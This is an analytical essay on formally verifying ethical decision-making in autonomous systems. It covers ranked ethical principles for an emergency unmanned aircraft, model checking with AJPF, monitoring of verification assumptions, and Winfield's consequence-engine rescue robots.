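AJPF's property language can refer to an agent's beliefs but has no terms for ethical concepts. Dennis and colleagues therefore made Ethan store beliefs about which plans apply, which ones the agent has tried, what each plan violates and what the selected plan violates. The belief `concern(φ)` means that the selected plan risks violating *φ*. The belief `others_violate(L)` means that every untried plan risks violating at least one principle in the list *L*.

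With these beliefs the researchers proved four properties:

| The selected plan risks | Then every untried plan risks | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the turn-right rule | At least one of the four violations | □(**B** concern(*φ*1) → **B** others_violate([*φ*1, *φ*2, *φ*3, *φ*4])) |
| Breaking the 500-foot rule | That, hitting objects or hitting an aircraft | □(**B** concern(*φ*2) → **B** others_violate([*φ*2, *φ*3, *φ*4])) |
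| Hitting objects on the ground | That or hitting an aircraft | □(**B** concern(*φ*3) → **B** others_violate([*φ*3, *φ*4])) |
| Hitting an aircraft | Hitting an aircraft | □(**B** concern(*φ*4) → **B** others_violate([*φ*4])) |

Each list starts with the principle in question and continues with the ones after it, which are at least as grave. Suppose the agent selects a plan whose gravest violation is *φ*3. By the third property, every untried plan risks violating *φ*3 or *φ*4, so none has a less grave worst violation. The same argument works for the other principles, so the four properties together show that the agent never selects a plan when an untried one has a less grave worst violation.

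A reader can check the agent's choices by hand. When it turns left, the other two plans both risk *φ*4, which is in the first list. When it returns to base, the only remaining plan is to land, which also risks *φ*4. When it chooses to land, it has no untried alternative, so the properties hold trivially.

The agent chooses only among plans it has not yet tried for its current goal. If turning left fails, the agent cannot try it again for that goal, even if it is still the least grave plan and the intruder has since changed course. The proof shows that the agent tries less grave plans first, but not that those plans would still fail by the time it moves on to a graver one.

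The four properties also leave the lower ranks unchecked. Suppose a bug made the agent try the emergency landing before the return to base. The only untried alternative would then be the return to base, which risks *φ*4. Since *φ*4 is in all four lists, every property would still hold, although the agent had needlessly put objects on the ground at risk. In the fuel scenario, an agent that landed among the power lines instead of on the empty road would likewise satisfy the corresponding properties, because the worst violation at each site has rank 4.

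The properties are stricter than the policy in one respect. The turn-right rule and the 500-foot rule have the same rank, so an agent choosing which to break could properly break either. But the second list leaves out *φ*1, so the checker would report an error if the agent broke the 500-foot rule while a plan that broke only the turn-right rule remained untried. No plan in this scenario raises the problem.

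Dennis and colleagues write that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option, but someone still has to write those properties and notice if one is missing. Mermet, in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, instead starts with an ethical rule that ranks conflicting moral rules and derives from it the formal properties the agent must satisfy. If the derivation is correct, these properties should also cover the lower ranks.

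In the intruder proof, the other aircraft could appear or disappear at any moment, so every plan could succeed or fail. AJPF explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds per property on an ordinary desktop computer. The researchers call the work preliminary and leave open how well the method scales. They also dislike having to give the agent beliefs only for the proof, because beliefs can affect what a program does.

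### A slight risk to a person, a certain loss of property

The policy records whether a plan risks violating a principle, but not how likely the violation is or how bad it would be. If the aircraft must choose between landing in a field with one walker at its far edge and landing on a substation that it would certainly destroy, the agent chooses the substation. It makes the same choice whether the risk to the walker is one in ten, when many people would agree with it, or one in ten million, when fewer would.

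It also doesn't account for the number of people at risk. A plan violates "do not collide with people" once, whether the field contains one person or fifty. Suppose the agent has to choose between a field with power lines and one person, and a field with a crowd but no power lines. The two fields tie at rank 5, but the power lines count against the first at rank 4, so the agent lands in the field with the crowd.

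The count also depends on how the policy's writer divides up the principles. A plan that hits a light and a sign commits one violation if a single principle covers airport equipment, but two if lights and signs have separate principles, and it may then lose to a plan it would otherwise have tied with. Dennis and Fisher point out that Ethan treats collisions with people and with aircraft as separate matters, although both are about safety.

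Almost any emergency landing carries some tiny risk to somebody. If the planner labels every such risk, all the plans have a violation at the top rank, so the choice depends only on the lower ranks and ignores how much danger each plan poses to people. If the planner labels only risks above some threshold, that threshold sets how much danger to a person is acceptable. This is arguably the most important ethical judgement in the system, and it would sit in the planner, outside both the policy that a regulator can read and the program that the checker examines.

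Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that nobody yet understands well how far ethical principles need annotations for severity and uncertainty, and they call this a practical as well as a philosophical challenge. They resist the obvious remedy of giving every outcome a number and letting the machine optimise over several goals at once, because they think this makes a system harder to understand and verify.

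This is a reasonable defence of strict ranking, at least for Ethan's job. A regulator can read five ranked principles and object to one of them, but would find it hard to judge a weight of 0.37 on power lines. Ethan also uses the ranking only when no lawful plan remains, so a remote risk to somebody does not stop the aircraft from flying normally.

Graded comparison can still be readable. GenEth, a system by Anderson and Anderson that Dennis and Fisher survey, learns its rule from the judgements of professional ethicists. It scores two options on each ethical feature and applies the rule to the differences, so it might choose a large loss of privacy for a smaller gain in a patient's safety. It can then justify the choice by citing the differences and the rule. An aircraft that worked this way could weigh a remote risk against a certain loss, but someone would have to supply the scores.

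### One policy for each context

Dennis and colleagues assume that the designer knows every context in advance and that the aircraft is only ever in one at a time. The second assumption could easily fail in their own scenarios, for example if the aircraft runs low on fuel while avoiding the intruder. The intruder policy ranks collisions with aircraft and the fuel policy ranks collisions with people on the ground, but neither policy covers both, so neither determines which collision is worse.

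Ranks from different policies can't be compared, because each policy has its own list. People have rank 5 in the fuel policy and aircraft have rank 4 in the intruder policy, but this doesn't mean that hitting people is worse. The brake failure policy, which includes both, ranks a collision with a manned aircraft as worse than a collision with people.

The researchers acknowledge that if contexts overlapped, some principles would not be ranked against each other, and the agent would need a different way to select plans. For unknown contexts, they suggest that a second program could represent the place or situation the aircraft has entered. The aircraft would send this program general principles, such as "do not harm people", and receive the concrete outcomes that would breach them there. Whoever ran the program would therefore decide what counted as harm. The aircraft would not share its ranking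 of the principles. The researchers left both the different selection method and the second program to future work.

A partial order, which leaves some pairs of principles unranked, would require fewer judgements from the policy's author. In its simplest form, the agent would prefer one plan to another only if the first plan's violations were some but not all of the second's. This rule needs no ranking, and in the fuel scenario it eliminates the field with power lines, but it doesn't determine a choice between the road and the people. Adding the single judgement that people matter more than infrastructure resolves that choice.

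The drawback is that the agent will sometimes face two plans that the policy cannot compare. The property to prove would also have to change from "the selected plan is at least as good as every other" to "no other plan is better than the selected one", which permits any choice between plans that the policy cannot compare.

### Forbidden moves

Another approach sorts actions into obligatory, permissible and forbidden instead of ranking them. Ghosh and Smith's *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (2025) applies it to an unmanned aircraft taking off from an airport with obstacles such as buildings and support vehicles. The aircraft can stop, go forward or turn, and the model tracks its distance in steps of 50 metres. Moving forward is permissible, and entering take-off mode becomes obligatory if no obstacle is in the way. Turning right at a certain distance is forbidden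 if the aircraft would meet an obstacle there.

The algorithm first connects every state of the model to every other state. It then replaces each transition that involves a forbidden action with a loop that keeps the aircraft in its current state. The remaining paths contain only admissible moves, and the model checker NuSMV can search them for one that ends in take-off.

Ghosh and Smith used NuSMV to answer six questions about models with between 3 and 40 obstacles, and each answer took 41 to 116 milliseconds. Most of the questions are about whether a suitable path exists, such as one on which the aircraft eventually takes off. A yes in that case means that the aircraft can take off by admissible moves, but doesn't guarantee that it will. The questions don't cover whether the aircraft could perform a forbidden action, because the algorithm has already removed those actions from the model.

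The method suits an aircraft on the ground, which can wait if every move is forbidden. It would not help in the fuel scenario, where each of the three landing sites involves something a designer would want to forbid. If the algorithm deleted all three, the modelled aircraft would stay in the air forever. *Formal Raising* mentions a 2026 extension by the same researchers that allows for changing surroundings and several agents.

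### Hard rules and reported ties

*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, October 2026) keeps the ranking and extends it. The work concerns AI systems in general, and Drechsler and Plump implemented it as a short C program. Each ethical property has a priority, and the program compares two actions by counting violations from the highest priority down, as Ethan does. In their example, an attacker asks where somebody is. A truthful answer endangers a life (priority 100) and a false one only violates truthfulness (priority 50), so the program prefers the lie. It needs no exception that permits lying to save a life, and it still records the lie as a violation.

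The first addition is the hard rule. The program rejects any action that breaks a hard rule if an alternative breaks none, regardless of the priorities. The paper gives the example of non-discrimination, which sensibly rules out a discriminatory action when the alternative is a minor inconvenience. But protecting life is not a hard rule in the paper's table, so the program would also endanger a life to avoid discriminating.

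A hard rule therefore acts as an extra rank above all the others and makes the ordering more rigid. If the turn-right rule in the intruder scenario were hard, the agent could not turn left while it had any other option. It would return to base instead, risking a collision to avoid breaking a traffic rule. Drechsler and Plump concede that even the ordinary priorities may be too rigid and that a better version might need partial orders, thresholds or a way to handle uncertainty.

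The second addition deals with ties. If two actions have the same number of violations at every priority, they are equally ethical under Ethan's definition. The program in *Formal Raising* reports that the ethical model does not determine which to choose. A person can then make the choice, the designers can add a property, or the system can use a criterion unrelated to ethics. A pilotless aircraft low on fuel may have no time to ask anyone and would have to use such a criterion, perhaps the shorter distance.

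The report is still useful to the designers afterwards. From a tie between a field with one person and a field with a crowd, they would learn that their policy needs a principle about numbers. But if the first field also had power lines, the counts would differ, and the program would choose the field with the crowd without reporting anything.

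## What does a proof about an agent's beliefs say about the world?

The maker of a rescue robot might want to promise either of these:

- Belief formula: □(**B** danger → ◇**A** help)
- World formula: □(danger → ◇**A** help)

The belief formula means that the robot eventually helps whenever it believes a person is in danger. The world formula means that the robot eventually helps whenever a person is actually in danger. A model checker can settle the belief formula by examining the program, because the belief is an entry in the program's store and the action is a step in one of its plans. It cannot settle the world formula this way, because a person can be in danger without anything in the program changing, for example when they lie under rubble that no sensor reaches.

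To get from one formula to the other, the maker needs a premise about the sensors:

□(danger → ◇**B** danger)

Suppose that whenever a person is in danger, the robot eventually believes it, and that whenever the robot believes it, the robot eventually helps. Then whenever a person is in danger, the robot eventually helps. To conclude that the person is rescued, the maker must also assume that the help works. That assumption, and the assumption that the robot will recognize danger, are not about the program.

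The AJPF model checker has an operator, **P**, for facts outside the agent. These are facts about the stand-in environment that the researchers wrote, so a proof of a formula using **P** would apply to the real world only as far as that environment matches it. Fisher's slides for a 2015 talk include a requirement with the same difficulty: if a patient is in danger, a controller believes with 95% probability that a helper robot will want to assist within two minutes. Since the condition is about a patient and the conclusion is about software, a proof would need a model of how information about the patient's state reaches the controller.

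### A satellite that tries to hold its place

In *Practical Verification*, Dennis and colleagues first check the agent in isolation from the world, against every combination of reports. They then add facts about sensors, motors and controllers as explicit premises.

One case study was a satellite agent that its programmers had written without verification in mind. The agent has to take and hold a position in a formation in low Earth orbit. If a fuel line breaks, it has to switch the thruster to a second line. A translating program turns measurements such as fuel pressure into facts such as `broken(x)`, so the researchers could list every fact it might report by reading its code. They assumed that the agent reasons instantly, so these reports changed only when it acted.

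| Premises | What the agent eventually believes | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and flying succeed; no thruster breaks | It is holding the middle position | 33 | 10 s |
| Planning succeeds; any thruster may break | It is holding the position, or a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Planning and flying succeed; only thruster x may break, and switching lines always repairs it | It is holding the middle position | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |

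"Planning succeeds" means whenever the agent asks for a plan, it eventually gets one. "Flying succeeds" means after the agent carries out the plan, it eventually believes it has arrived. The researchers let only one thruster break in the last check because the conditions for the other two made the model too large to build in reasonable time.

None of these results establishes where the satellite is. To establish that, Dennis and colleagues would add the premise that the satellite is in the middle whenever it believes it is, and somebody would have to justify that premise by analysing the sensors.

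The checks also improved the program, which had already gone through simulation and hardware tests. They exposed cases in which reports changed quickly, such as a report that a thruster had broken again just after the agent repaired it, or a report of a break that arrived after the agent had abandoned the manoeuvre. The researchers added plans for these cases.

### Reports that make no physical sense

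Ten yes-or-no reports have 1,024 possible combinations, which give more than a million sequences over two steps, and many of these describe situations that could never occur. Dennis and colleagues also checked a cruise control agent that receives four reports: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is accelerating, and the driver is braking. In four of the 16 combinations, the driver is both accelerating and braking. The researchers kept these cases and pointed out that a faulty sensor could produce such reports even if the situation itself could not occur.

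Leaving combinations out saves a lot of computation. In *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021) checked a similar agent with all 16 combinations, and then with the two constraints that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and that the driver has accelerated before the car reaches the speed limit. The constraints cut the search from 7,378 states to 2,947 and the running time from about 12 minutes to four and a half. For a simulated Mars rover, the unconstrained check ran out of memory, while the constrained one finished in 51 seconds.

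Each constraint is also an assumption about the world. Ferrando and colleagues changed the cruise control program so that the car no longer overrode its driver. They wanted to prove that the car would never stay in a state where it believed neither that it was safe nor that it was braking. The property failed when all combinations were allowed, because a driver who kept accelerating in unsafe conditions would stop the car from ever braking. The checker proved the property once they added the constraint that drivers never do this. The researchers then ran the program in a simulator and found that they could crash the car by accelerating when it was unsafe. The proof was still valid, but it applied only to drivers who met the constraint.

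### The case for proving what an agent tries to do

In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher and colleagues treat the restriction to beliefs as more than a concession to difficulty. They argue that it captures a distinction people care about, between causing danger by accident and causing it deliberately. They call an agent "innocent" if the robot hurts somebody because its information was wrong. They consider it potentially more serious if the agent knew of the danger and went ahead, and they doubt that many safeguards would help against such a machine.

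Fisher and colleagues also compare the agent with a person. They write that people count as behaving safely if they take into account all the information they have access to and competently choose the safest option they can see, even if they aren't right about everything. Fisher and colleagues therefore treat whether the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs and how accurate those beliefs are as separate questions. Their proofs answer only the first question.

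Dennis and colleagues' example of a robot that lifts rubble off survivors shows why they consider it reasonable to prove claims about an agent's beliefs. They could not prove that the robot would eventually believe the person was free, since the rubble might never clear. They did prove that once the robot believes it knows where the person is, it eventually either intends to free them or believes they are already free, and it would be hard to demand more of a human rescuer.

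However, the comparison with people supports a stricter standard than the formulas do, because people also blame each other for not looking. A sincere belief that the lane was empty does not excuse a driver who changes lanes without checking the mirror and hits a cyclist. An agent that never reads its camera never believes that anyone is in danger, so it satisfies the belief formula in every execution. The standard proposed by Fisher and colleagues would exclude this agent because it ignores information it can access, but the formula would not. The agent's maker has to add properties that require it to look, like the requirement that the aircraft agent keep polling its radio link.

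### Where the belief and the world come apart

For the cruise control agent, Dennis and colleagues proved □(**A** accelerate → **B** safe), which means that the agent accelerates only when it believes it is safe. A separate program calculates whether it is safe, using the cars' positions, speeds, braking power and reaction time. If its programmer forgot to include the distance a car covers before it reacts (15 metres at 30 metres per second with a half-second reaction time), the agent would accelerate when it was too close to the car in front, and the formula would still hold.

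Actions can fail as well. The operator **A** records what the agent did, not whether the action worked, so a car whose brakes have failed can satisfy a formula that requires it to brake.

Other gaps come from cases that nobody included. The satellite study left out corrupted messages and malicious agents. In the search for survivors on a grid of nine squares, Dennis and colleagues wanted to prove that the robot would find the person. They had to assume accurate sensors and working motors. They also had to assume that the person stays still, because the robot may never find a survivor who crawls into a square it has already searched. They discovered that they needed this last assumption when the proof failed without it. If a report is missing from the list of inputs, the proof still succeeds, so researchers get no such warning.

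Wrong ethical labels are harder still to notice. Suppose the low-fuel aircraft has two places to land, a field and an empty road. A school group is having lunch under the trees at the edge of the field, but the planner uses a map that shows the field as empty. With the ranks from the fuel policy, the labels are:

| Site | Label from the planner | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Damage to own aircraft (1) | Collision with people (5), the 500-foot rule (2), damage to own aircraft (1) |
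| Road | Damage to critical infrastructure (4), the 500-foot rule (2) | The same |

The agent compares a worst violation of rank 1 for the field with one of rank 4 for the road, so it lands in the field and hits the children. With the correct label, the field's rank would have been 5, and the agent would have landed on the road, where nobody would have been hurt.

Every proof about the agent remains valid. It did not choose a plan when, according to the labels, an untried plan's worst violation was less grave. It did not land on the road while it believed an empty field was available. It chose the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs", which is what Dennis and colleagues set out to prove.

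A more thorough check would not have helped, because the model does not distinguish an empty field from one that the planner wrongly labels as empty. In one of the aircraft proofs, the checker tried plans with every combination of violated principles. Such a check includes an aircraft that faces exactly these two labels, and it correctly approves the landing in the field.

### An older dispute about proofs and machines

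Computer scientists argued about the value of such proofs long before anyone applied them to ethics. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians read its proof, explain it to each other, use it and find mistakes in it. Proofs about programs are so long and tedious that nobody checks them this way.

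That is true of the satellite, in that nobody will read 16,609 states. But people can read the formula and the premises, which take up a few lines.

Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, argued that a proof can show what follows from a description of a program and a machine, but not whether a physical machine fits that description, which is an empirical question. Critics replied that verification researchers had never claimed otherwise.

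Some later definitions incorporate Fetzer's point. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, a 2021 paper, treats an assumption as a restriction on whatever is unknown about a system, such as its starting state. A successful verification then guarantees the property only when that restriction holds. Fetzer was mainly concerned with whether a computer executes its instructions as described, but engineers also need evidence about the aircraft's camera, map and planner.

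### Proving the missing premises separately

For the cruise control agent, some of that evidence already existed. Loos and colleagues had used a hybrid model, which includes the physics of the cars, to prove that cars do not collide if they accelerate only when a safe-distance formula holds. Dennis and colleagues proved that their agent follows this restriction. If another program evaluates the formula correctly, the two results support a conclusion about collisions, not only beliefs.

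In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) combined two kinds of model checking in a similar way. In a platoon, a professional driver leads and the vehicles behind follow automatically. To join in the middle, a vehicle sends a request to the leader. The leader then instructs the vehicle behind the chosen place to drop back. Once there is a gap of about 17 metres, the leader sends an agreement, and the driver of the joining vehicle changes lane.

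With AJPF, the researchers proved that the joining agent starts the lane change only when it believes it has the leader's agreement. Because this does not establish that there is a gap, they also modelled a leader and three other vehicles in Uppaal, a checker for systems with clocks, and proved that whenever a vehicle has received an agreement, the vehicle behind the chosen place has made room. The AJPF verification took around 12 hours, and the Uppaal verification took less than three seconds.

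Kamali and colleagues also proved that the two sets of results can be combined under three conditions. No formula in the requirements may mix beliefs with time limits. The environment in the AJPF check must allow everything that the timed model of the vehicles and their messages allows. The simplified agents in Uppaal must have the same timing as the real ones.

The combination still leaves gaps. The researchers did not verify the vehicles' speed and steering controllers, which they left to control engineers, and they assumed that a vehicle always adjusts its spacing in time. They built the Uppaal model by hand and compared it with the agent code by checking formulas drawn from the model. The code also lacks the procedures for handling delayed messages, including the one that dissolves the platoon, because AJPF could not verify any property once they were added. This omission is serious because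 a late message is an obvious way for a vehicle to form a false belief about its spacing.

Engineers can also replace a premise such as "the sensors are correct" with a probability. Dennis and colleagues hoped to prove, for example, that an agent whose sensor data and actions are each reliable 98% of the time will, in 97% of cases, never come to believe that it is in a bad state. The PRISM calculation for head-on approaches was an early step toward such results. A result of this kind is only as good as the figure for sensor reliability, which has to come from tests in conditions like those the machine will meet.

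### Watching for a broken assumption

No one can confirm an assumption about the environment before knowing what the environment will be. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, therefore propose verifying a component before use and monitoring its assumptions while it runs. Ferrando and colleagues do this by writing the assumptions once and generating from them both the environment for the model checker and a monitor for the running system. When the simulated driver accelerated in unsafe conditions, the monitor immediately reported that the car had left the conditions covered by the proof. It took about half a millisecond to process each event.

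Reporting a violation is useful only if the report triggers a response. Luckcuck describes a car whose designers verified in a model of traffic that it keeps a safe distance. If another vehicle comes closer than the model allows, the car makes a safe stop.

Monitors can also check the output of a neural network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) shows how to calculate the weakest condition that a network's outputs must meet for the rest of the system to be safe. "Weakest" means that the condition excludes no more outputs than necessary. A monitor then checks whether the actual outputs meet this condition.

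A monitor's input limits what it can detect. The monitor built by Ferrando and colleagues receives the agent's actions and the same reports as the agent, so it can detect a combination or sequence of reports that the assumptions rule out, but not a false report that looks normal. For example, it would not raise an alarm if a planner labeled an occupied field as empty. The alarms also need checking. Sokolsky and colleagues note that the software library that delivers input to a program may change the input's format, so they add a proof that an alarm corresponds to a real violation. According to *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), most monitoring tools in use have not been verified.

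Some assumptions cannot be monitored as written. The satellite proofs assume that a requested plan eventually arrives. A plan that has not arrived after an hour may still arrive later, so no finite record can refute the assumption. Besides true and false, monitors for temporal logic commonly have a third verdict for cases that the record so far does not decide. To get a useful alarm, the engineer has to replace "eventually" with a deadline and prove the satellite's properties again under the new assumption.

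An alarm must also come early enough to help. *Agents as Software* (2026), which is about software agents that use language models, separates violations that a system can still correct from those past a point of no return. For example, a satellite can request another plan if the first is late, but if an aircraft's camera first shows the children a second before touchdown, it is too late to land on the road instead.

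## Can a robot that predicts harm be verified?

The emergency aircraft relies on a planner to label each plan with the harm it risks. A robot could instead predict the harm by simulating what would happen to itself and to the people nearby if it took each possible action. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a small robot that does this, using a component they called a consequence engine.

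### Simulate, score, override

In the introductory example, a person is walking towards a hole in the ground and a robot is close enough to block their path. The consequence engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller. It simulates the next few seconds for each action open to the robot, assuming the person keeps going in a straight line at the same speed. It then scores the result separately for the robot and the human: 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

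| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human's score is the same under every action, the robot keeps to the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action with the lowest score for the human. Here that action is "ahead right", so the robot bumps into the person before they reach the hole. Winfield and colleagues note that these rules resemble Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm.

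The rule can fail to protect the robot because it ignores the robot's own score whenever the human's scores differ at all. Suppose the human is standing safely away from the hole, and one of the robot's four actions would make it bump into them. The rule then returns the other three actions as equally good, including the one that takes the robot into the hole.

*How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, a later talk (Winfield, 2025), describes the chosen action as the one with the lowest combined score. This rule selects the same action in this example, because "ahead right" totals 8 and the others total 10 or 20. But if a collision scored 6, "ahead right" would total 12, and the robot would let the person fall.

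### Thirty-three runs with two humans

For the experiments, the researchers used e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, and a virtual hole 60 cm square. A second e-puck played the human. It could not detect the hole but swerved around obstacles, so the first robot could save it by getting in its way. A laptop ran the simulations at about 600 times real speed, so in half a second it could simulate ten seconds of movement for each of 30 possible destinations. Because there were so many options, the researchers replaced the simple table with a weighted sum, which drew the robot towards its goal and more strongly towards anyone in danger.

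On its own, the robot always avoided the hole. When another robot, standing in for a human, headed for the hole, the first robot intercepted it every time. The researchers then added a second "human" at the same distance from the hole as the first. In 33 runs, the robot saved at least one of them about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time. Both fell in the remaining 14 or so runs.

The failures came from what Winfield calls dithering (*On internal models part 2 ethical robot*, 2014). The engine starts over every half second and keeps no memory of its last decision. This helps with one human, because each new simulation corrects the errors of the one before. With two, the robot can turn towards one, then towards the other, until it is too late to reach either. Its successes depended on small differences in where and when the robots started, which made one human appear to be in danger first.

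Winfield and colleagues left out a rule for choosing between the two humans because they thought it should have an ethical basis, not an engineering one. That is reasonable for a rule about whom to save. But a rule that the robot should stick with its first choice would probably have saved more of the humans, without requiring anyone to decide whose safety matters more.

### A hole in the middle of a grid

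Thirty-three runs are a small sample, and the weighted sum does not suit a model checker because arbitrary numbers produce a huge number of states. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield therefore wrote a new consequence engine, described in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), in a small language of their own, built on the same toolkit as Gwendolen. The prototype took less than a week.

For each action, the new engine first adds up the severity of the predicted outcomes for humans, and it keeps the actions with the lowest total. Among those, it keeps the ones with the lowest total for the robot, which closes the gap in the original rule. The totals also reflect how many people an action harms, which the aircraft's ranked principles could not do. But the results depend on the scores. If a collision scores 4 and a fall scores 10, the engine would let one person fall to avoid bumping into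 three.

Dennis and colleagues first checked the engine on a simple five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. The robot and two humans start along one side. At each step the robot can move to any square in a straight line, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fall in, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and a human who is about to step into it.

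The researchers therefore proved something weaker:

□((**B** danger(h1) ∧ **B** path_to(h1)) → □¬**B** h1(hole))

If the robot believes that the first human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen. The same held for the second human. This is surprising at first, because both humans can be in danger at once and the robot can go to only one of them.

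The robot's first move explains this result. The robot cannot tell that the humans are in danger until they have moved, so it first heads for its goal, and it always stops in the same far corner. Whenever both humans were then in danger, the hole lay between the robot and the second human. The robot had no safe path to that human, so the condition in the formula was false and the property held, even though nobody rescued that human.

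The probabilistic checker PRISM calculated that, in the grid model, the first human never falls and the second falls with probability 0.71875. Dennis and colleagues attribute the high probability to the move into the corner, and say the outcome would have been different if the robot had chosen at random between equally distant safe squares.

The figure is exact for the grid but is weak evidence about the e-pucks. In the grid at least one human always survives, whereas in the trials both fell into the hole in about 42% of runs. The simulated robot can cross the grid in one step, so it has no time to waver. The simulated humans also move at random, while the e-pucks that played humans drove steadily towards the hole.

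### The engine on its own

The researchers then removed the grid and checked the engine by itself, with four abstract actions. For each action, the environment could report any combination of four outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human collides with something, or the robot collides with something. Each action therefore had 16 possible combinations, and AJPF checked all 65,536 cases for the four actions together.

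It proved that the engine selects an action predicted to make a human fall only if a human would also fall under each of the other three actions. Similarly, the engine selects an action that sends the robot into the hole only if every other action would make the human fall, the robot fall or the human collide with something.

Unlike the result on the grid, this one does not depend on the layout of a particular world and applies wherever the engine runs. But it covers only what the simulator predicts, just as the aircraft proofs cover only what the agent believes.

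The check also left out the number of people harmed. The environment reported "human falls" at most once for each action, so a faulty engine would pass even if it let two people fall when only one had to.

Dennis and colleagues also acknowledge that the engine looks only one action ahead, so it cannot detect when a harmless action will leave it with only harmful ones. For example, the engine had no reason to reject the move into the far corner, because no human was in danger yet, but that move put the second human out of reach.

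### Asimov's laws as a test

These proofs covered a rewritten engine, not the Python program that had controlled the e-pucks. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, brought the proof closer to the robot's own code. The researchers used two NAOs, humanoid robots about 60 cm tall, and one again played the human.

Their starting point was a design by Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, in which a separate "ethical layer" checks the controller's proposals before the robot acts on them. Bremner and colleagues' version has four parts:

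- A simulator predicts the result of each proposed task. It assumes that the human is walking straight towards an object and does not know which objects are dangerous.
- A planner proposes new tasks if everything the controller suggested would leave the human too close to danger. It offers three points on the human's predicted path, beginning with the earliest one that the robot can reach in time.
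- A decision module compares the tasks and selects one.
- A recorder logs the positions, the predictions, the module's beliefs and the result of each comparison, with times, so that people can reconstruct a decision afterwards.

The planner matters because a layer that can only veto actions cannot rescue anyone unless the controller happens to propose a rescue. The e-puck's engine avoided this problem by simulating every point on a grid, which would take too long in most real settings.

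Bremner and colleagues used Asimov's three laws as the ethical rules: protect humans, obey them, and protect yourself, in that order. They wanted a short, familiar code to test the method with, and did not think robots should follow these laws. The decision module first compares two tasks by how far each keeps the human from danger. If both are good enough on that measure, it compares how close each brings the robot to a place where a human has ordered it to go, and then how far each keeps the robot from danger. An extended version settles any remaining choice by the robot's waiting time or walking distance.

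In one demonstration, the human walked towards a dangerous object while the robot was on its way to a safe one. The module compared five tasks: going to either object or to one of the three interception points. Going to either object or to the last interception point would have left the human too close to danger. The module selected the earlier of the two remaining points because it kept the robot further from danger. The robot's timing was slightly off and it approached from the side, but the human stopped. In another demonstration, the human had ordered the robot to go to the dangerous object. The robot first blocked the human's path and then obeyed.

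In most of the demonstrations, a robot counted as in danger when it was within one metre of the dangerous object. The researchers cut this distance to half a metre for the extended version because the arena was too small for the extra rules to work at one metre. The proofs are the same for either distance.

### Two tasks, three tasks

A program translates the decision module's Python code automatically into a model that AJPF can check. This is still a model and not the code itself, and Bremner and colleagues recommend building a checker that works on Python directly. They proved three properties, one for each law:

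- The module never selects a task if the alternative would keep the human safer, unless both are already safe enough.
- If it selects a task that leaves the robot further from where a human ordered it to go, the alternative would put the human in more danger.
- If it selects a task that puts the robot in more danger, the alternative would either put the human in more danger or leave the robot further from where it was ordered to go.

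These properties follow the article's explanations, but two of its printed formulas differ from them. The formula for the first law reverses the tasks, so it would forbid the module to select a task *because* it kept the human safer. The formula for the third law swaps danger to the human with danger to the robot. AJPF would have rejected the first formula as printed, so these are presumably misprints. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2019) deposited the verification files in a public archive, where a reader could check the formulas.

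| Tasks compared | Assumptions | States | Time for each property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | None | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three | None | Unknown | Stopped after a week |
| Three | Comparisons are consistent | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks enough, because the planner proposes three. But the module in the demonstrations compared five, because the controller's two suggestions stayed on the list. The difference is probably harmless. The module selects a task only if it beats every other task in a direct comparison, so adding tasks cannot make it select one that loses a comparison. AJPF did not check this argument, though.

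### Why the comparison has to be transitive

A module that never selected anything would satisfy all three properties, so the researchers also tried to prove that the module eventually selects one of the three tasks. The proof attempt failed quickly without further assumptions.

The module looks for a task that is better than all the others. Such a task may not exist if the comparison is circular, with task A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. To rule this out, the comparison must be transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

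A sensible-looking rule can break this requirement. Suppose the module treated two tasks as equally safe for the human whenever the distances differed by less than 15 cm, and then preferred the task that was safer for the robot:

| Task | Human's distance from danger | Robot's distance from danger |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 m | 0.6 m |
| B | 1.2 m | 0.8 m |
| C | 1.1 m | 1.0 m |

B beats A and C beats B, in each case because the human is about equally safe and the robot is safer. But A beats C, because the human's distances in those two tasks differ by 20 cm. No task beats both of the others, so the module would select nothing while the human kept walking.

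Bremner and colleagues avoided this by using a fixed threshold. All distances beyond the threshold count as equally good, and below it a greater distance is better. With real distances, this comparison cannot produce a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. AJPF still found cycles because the model leaves out the Python code that calculates the distances, so the check included sets of results that no real distances could produce.

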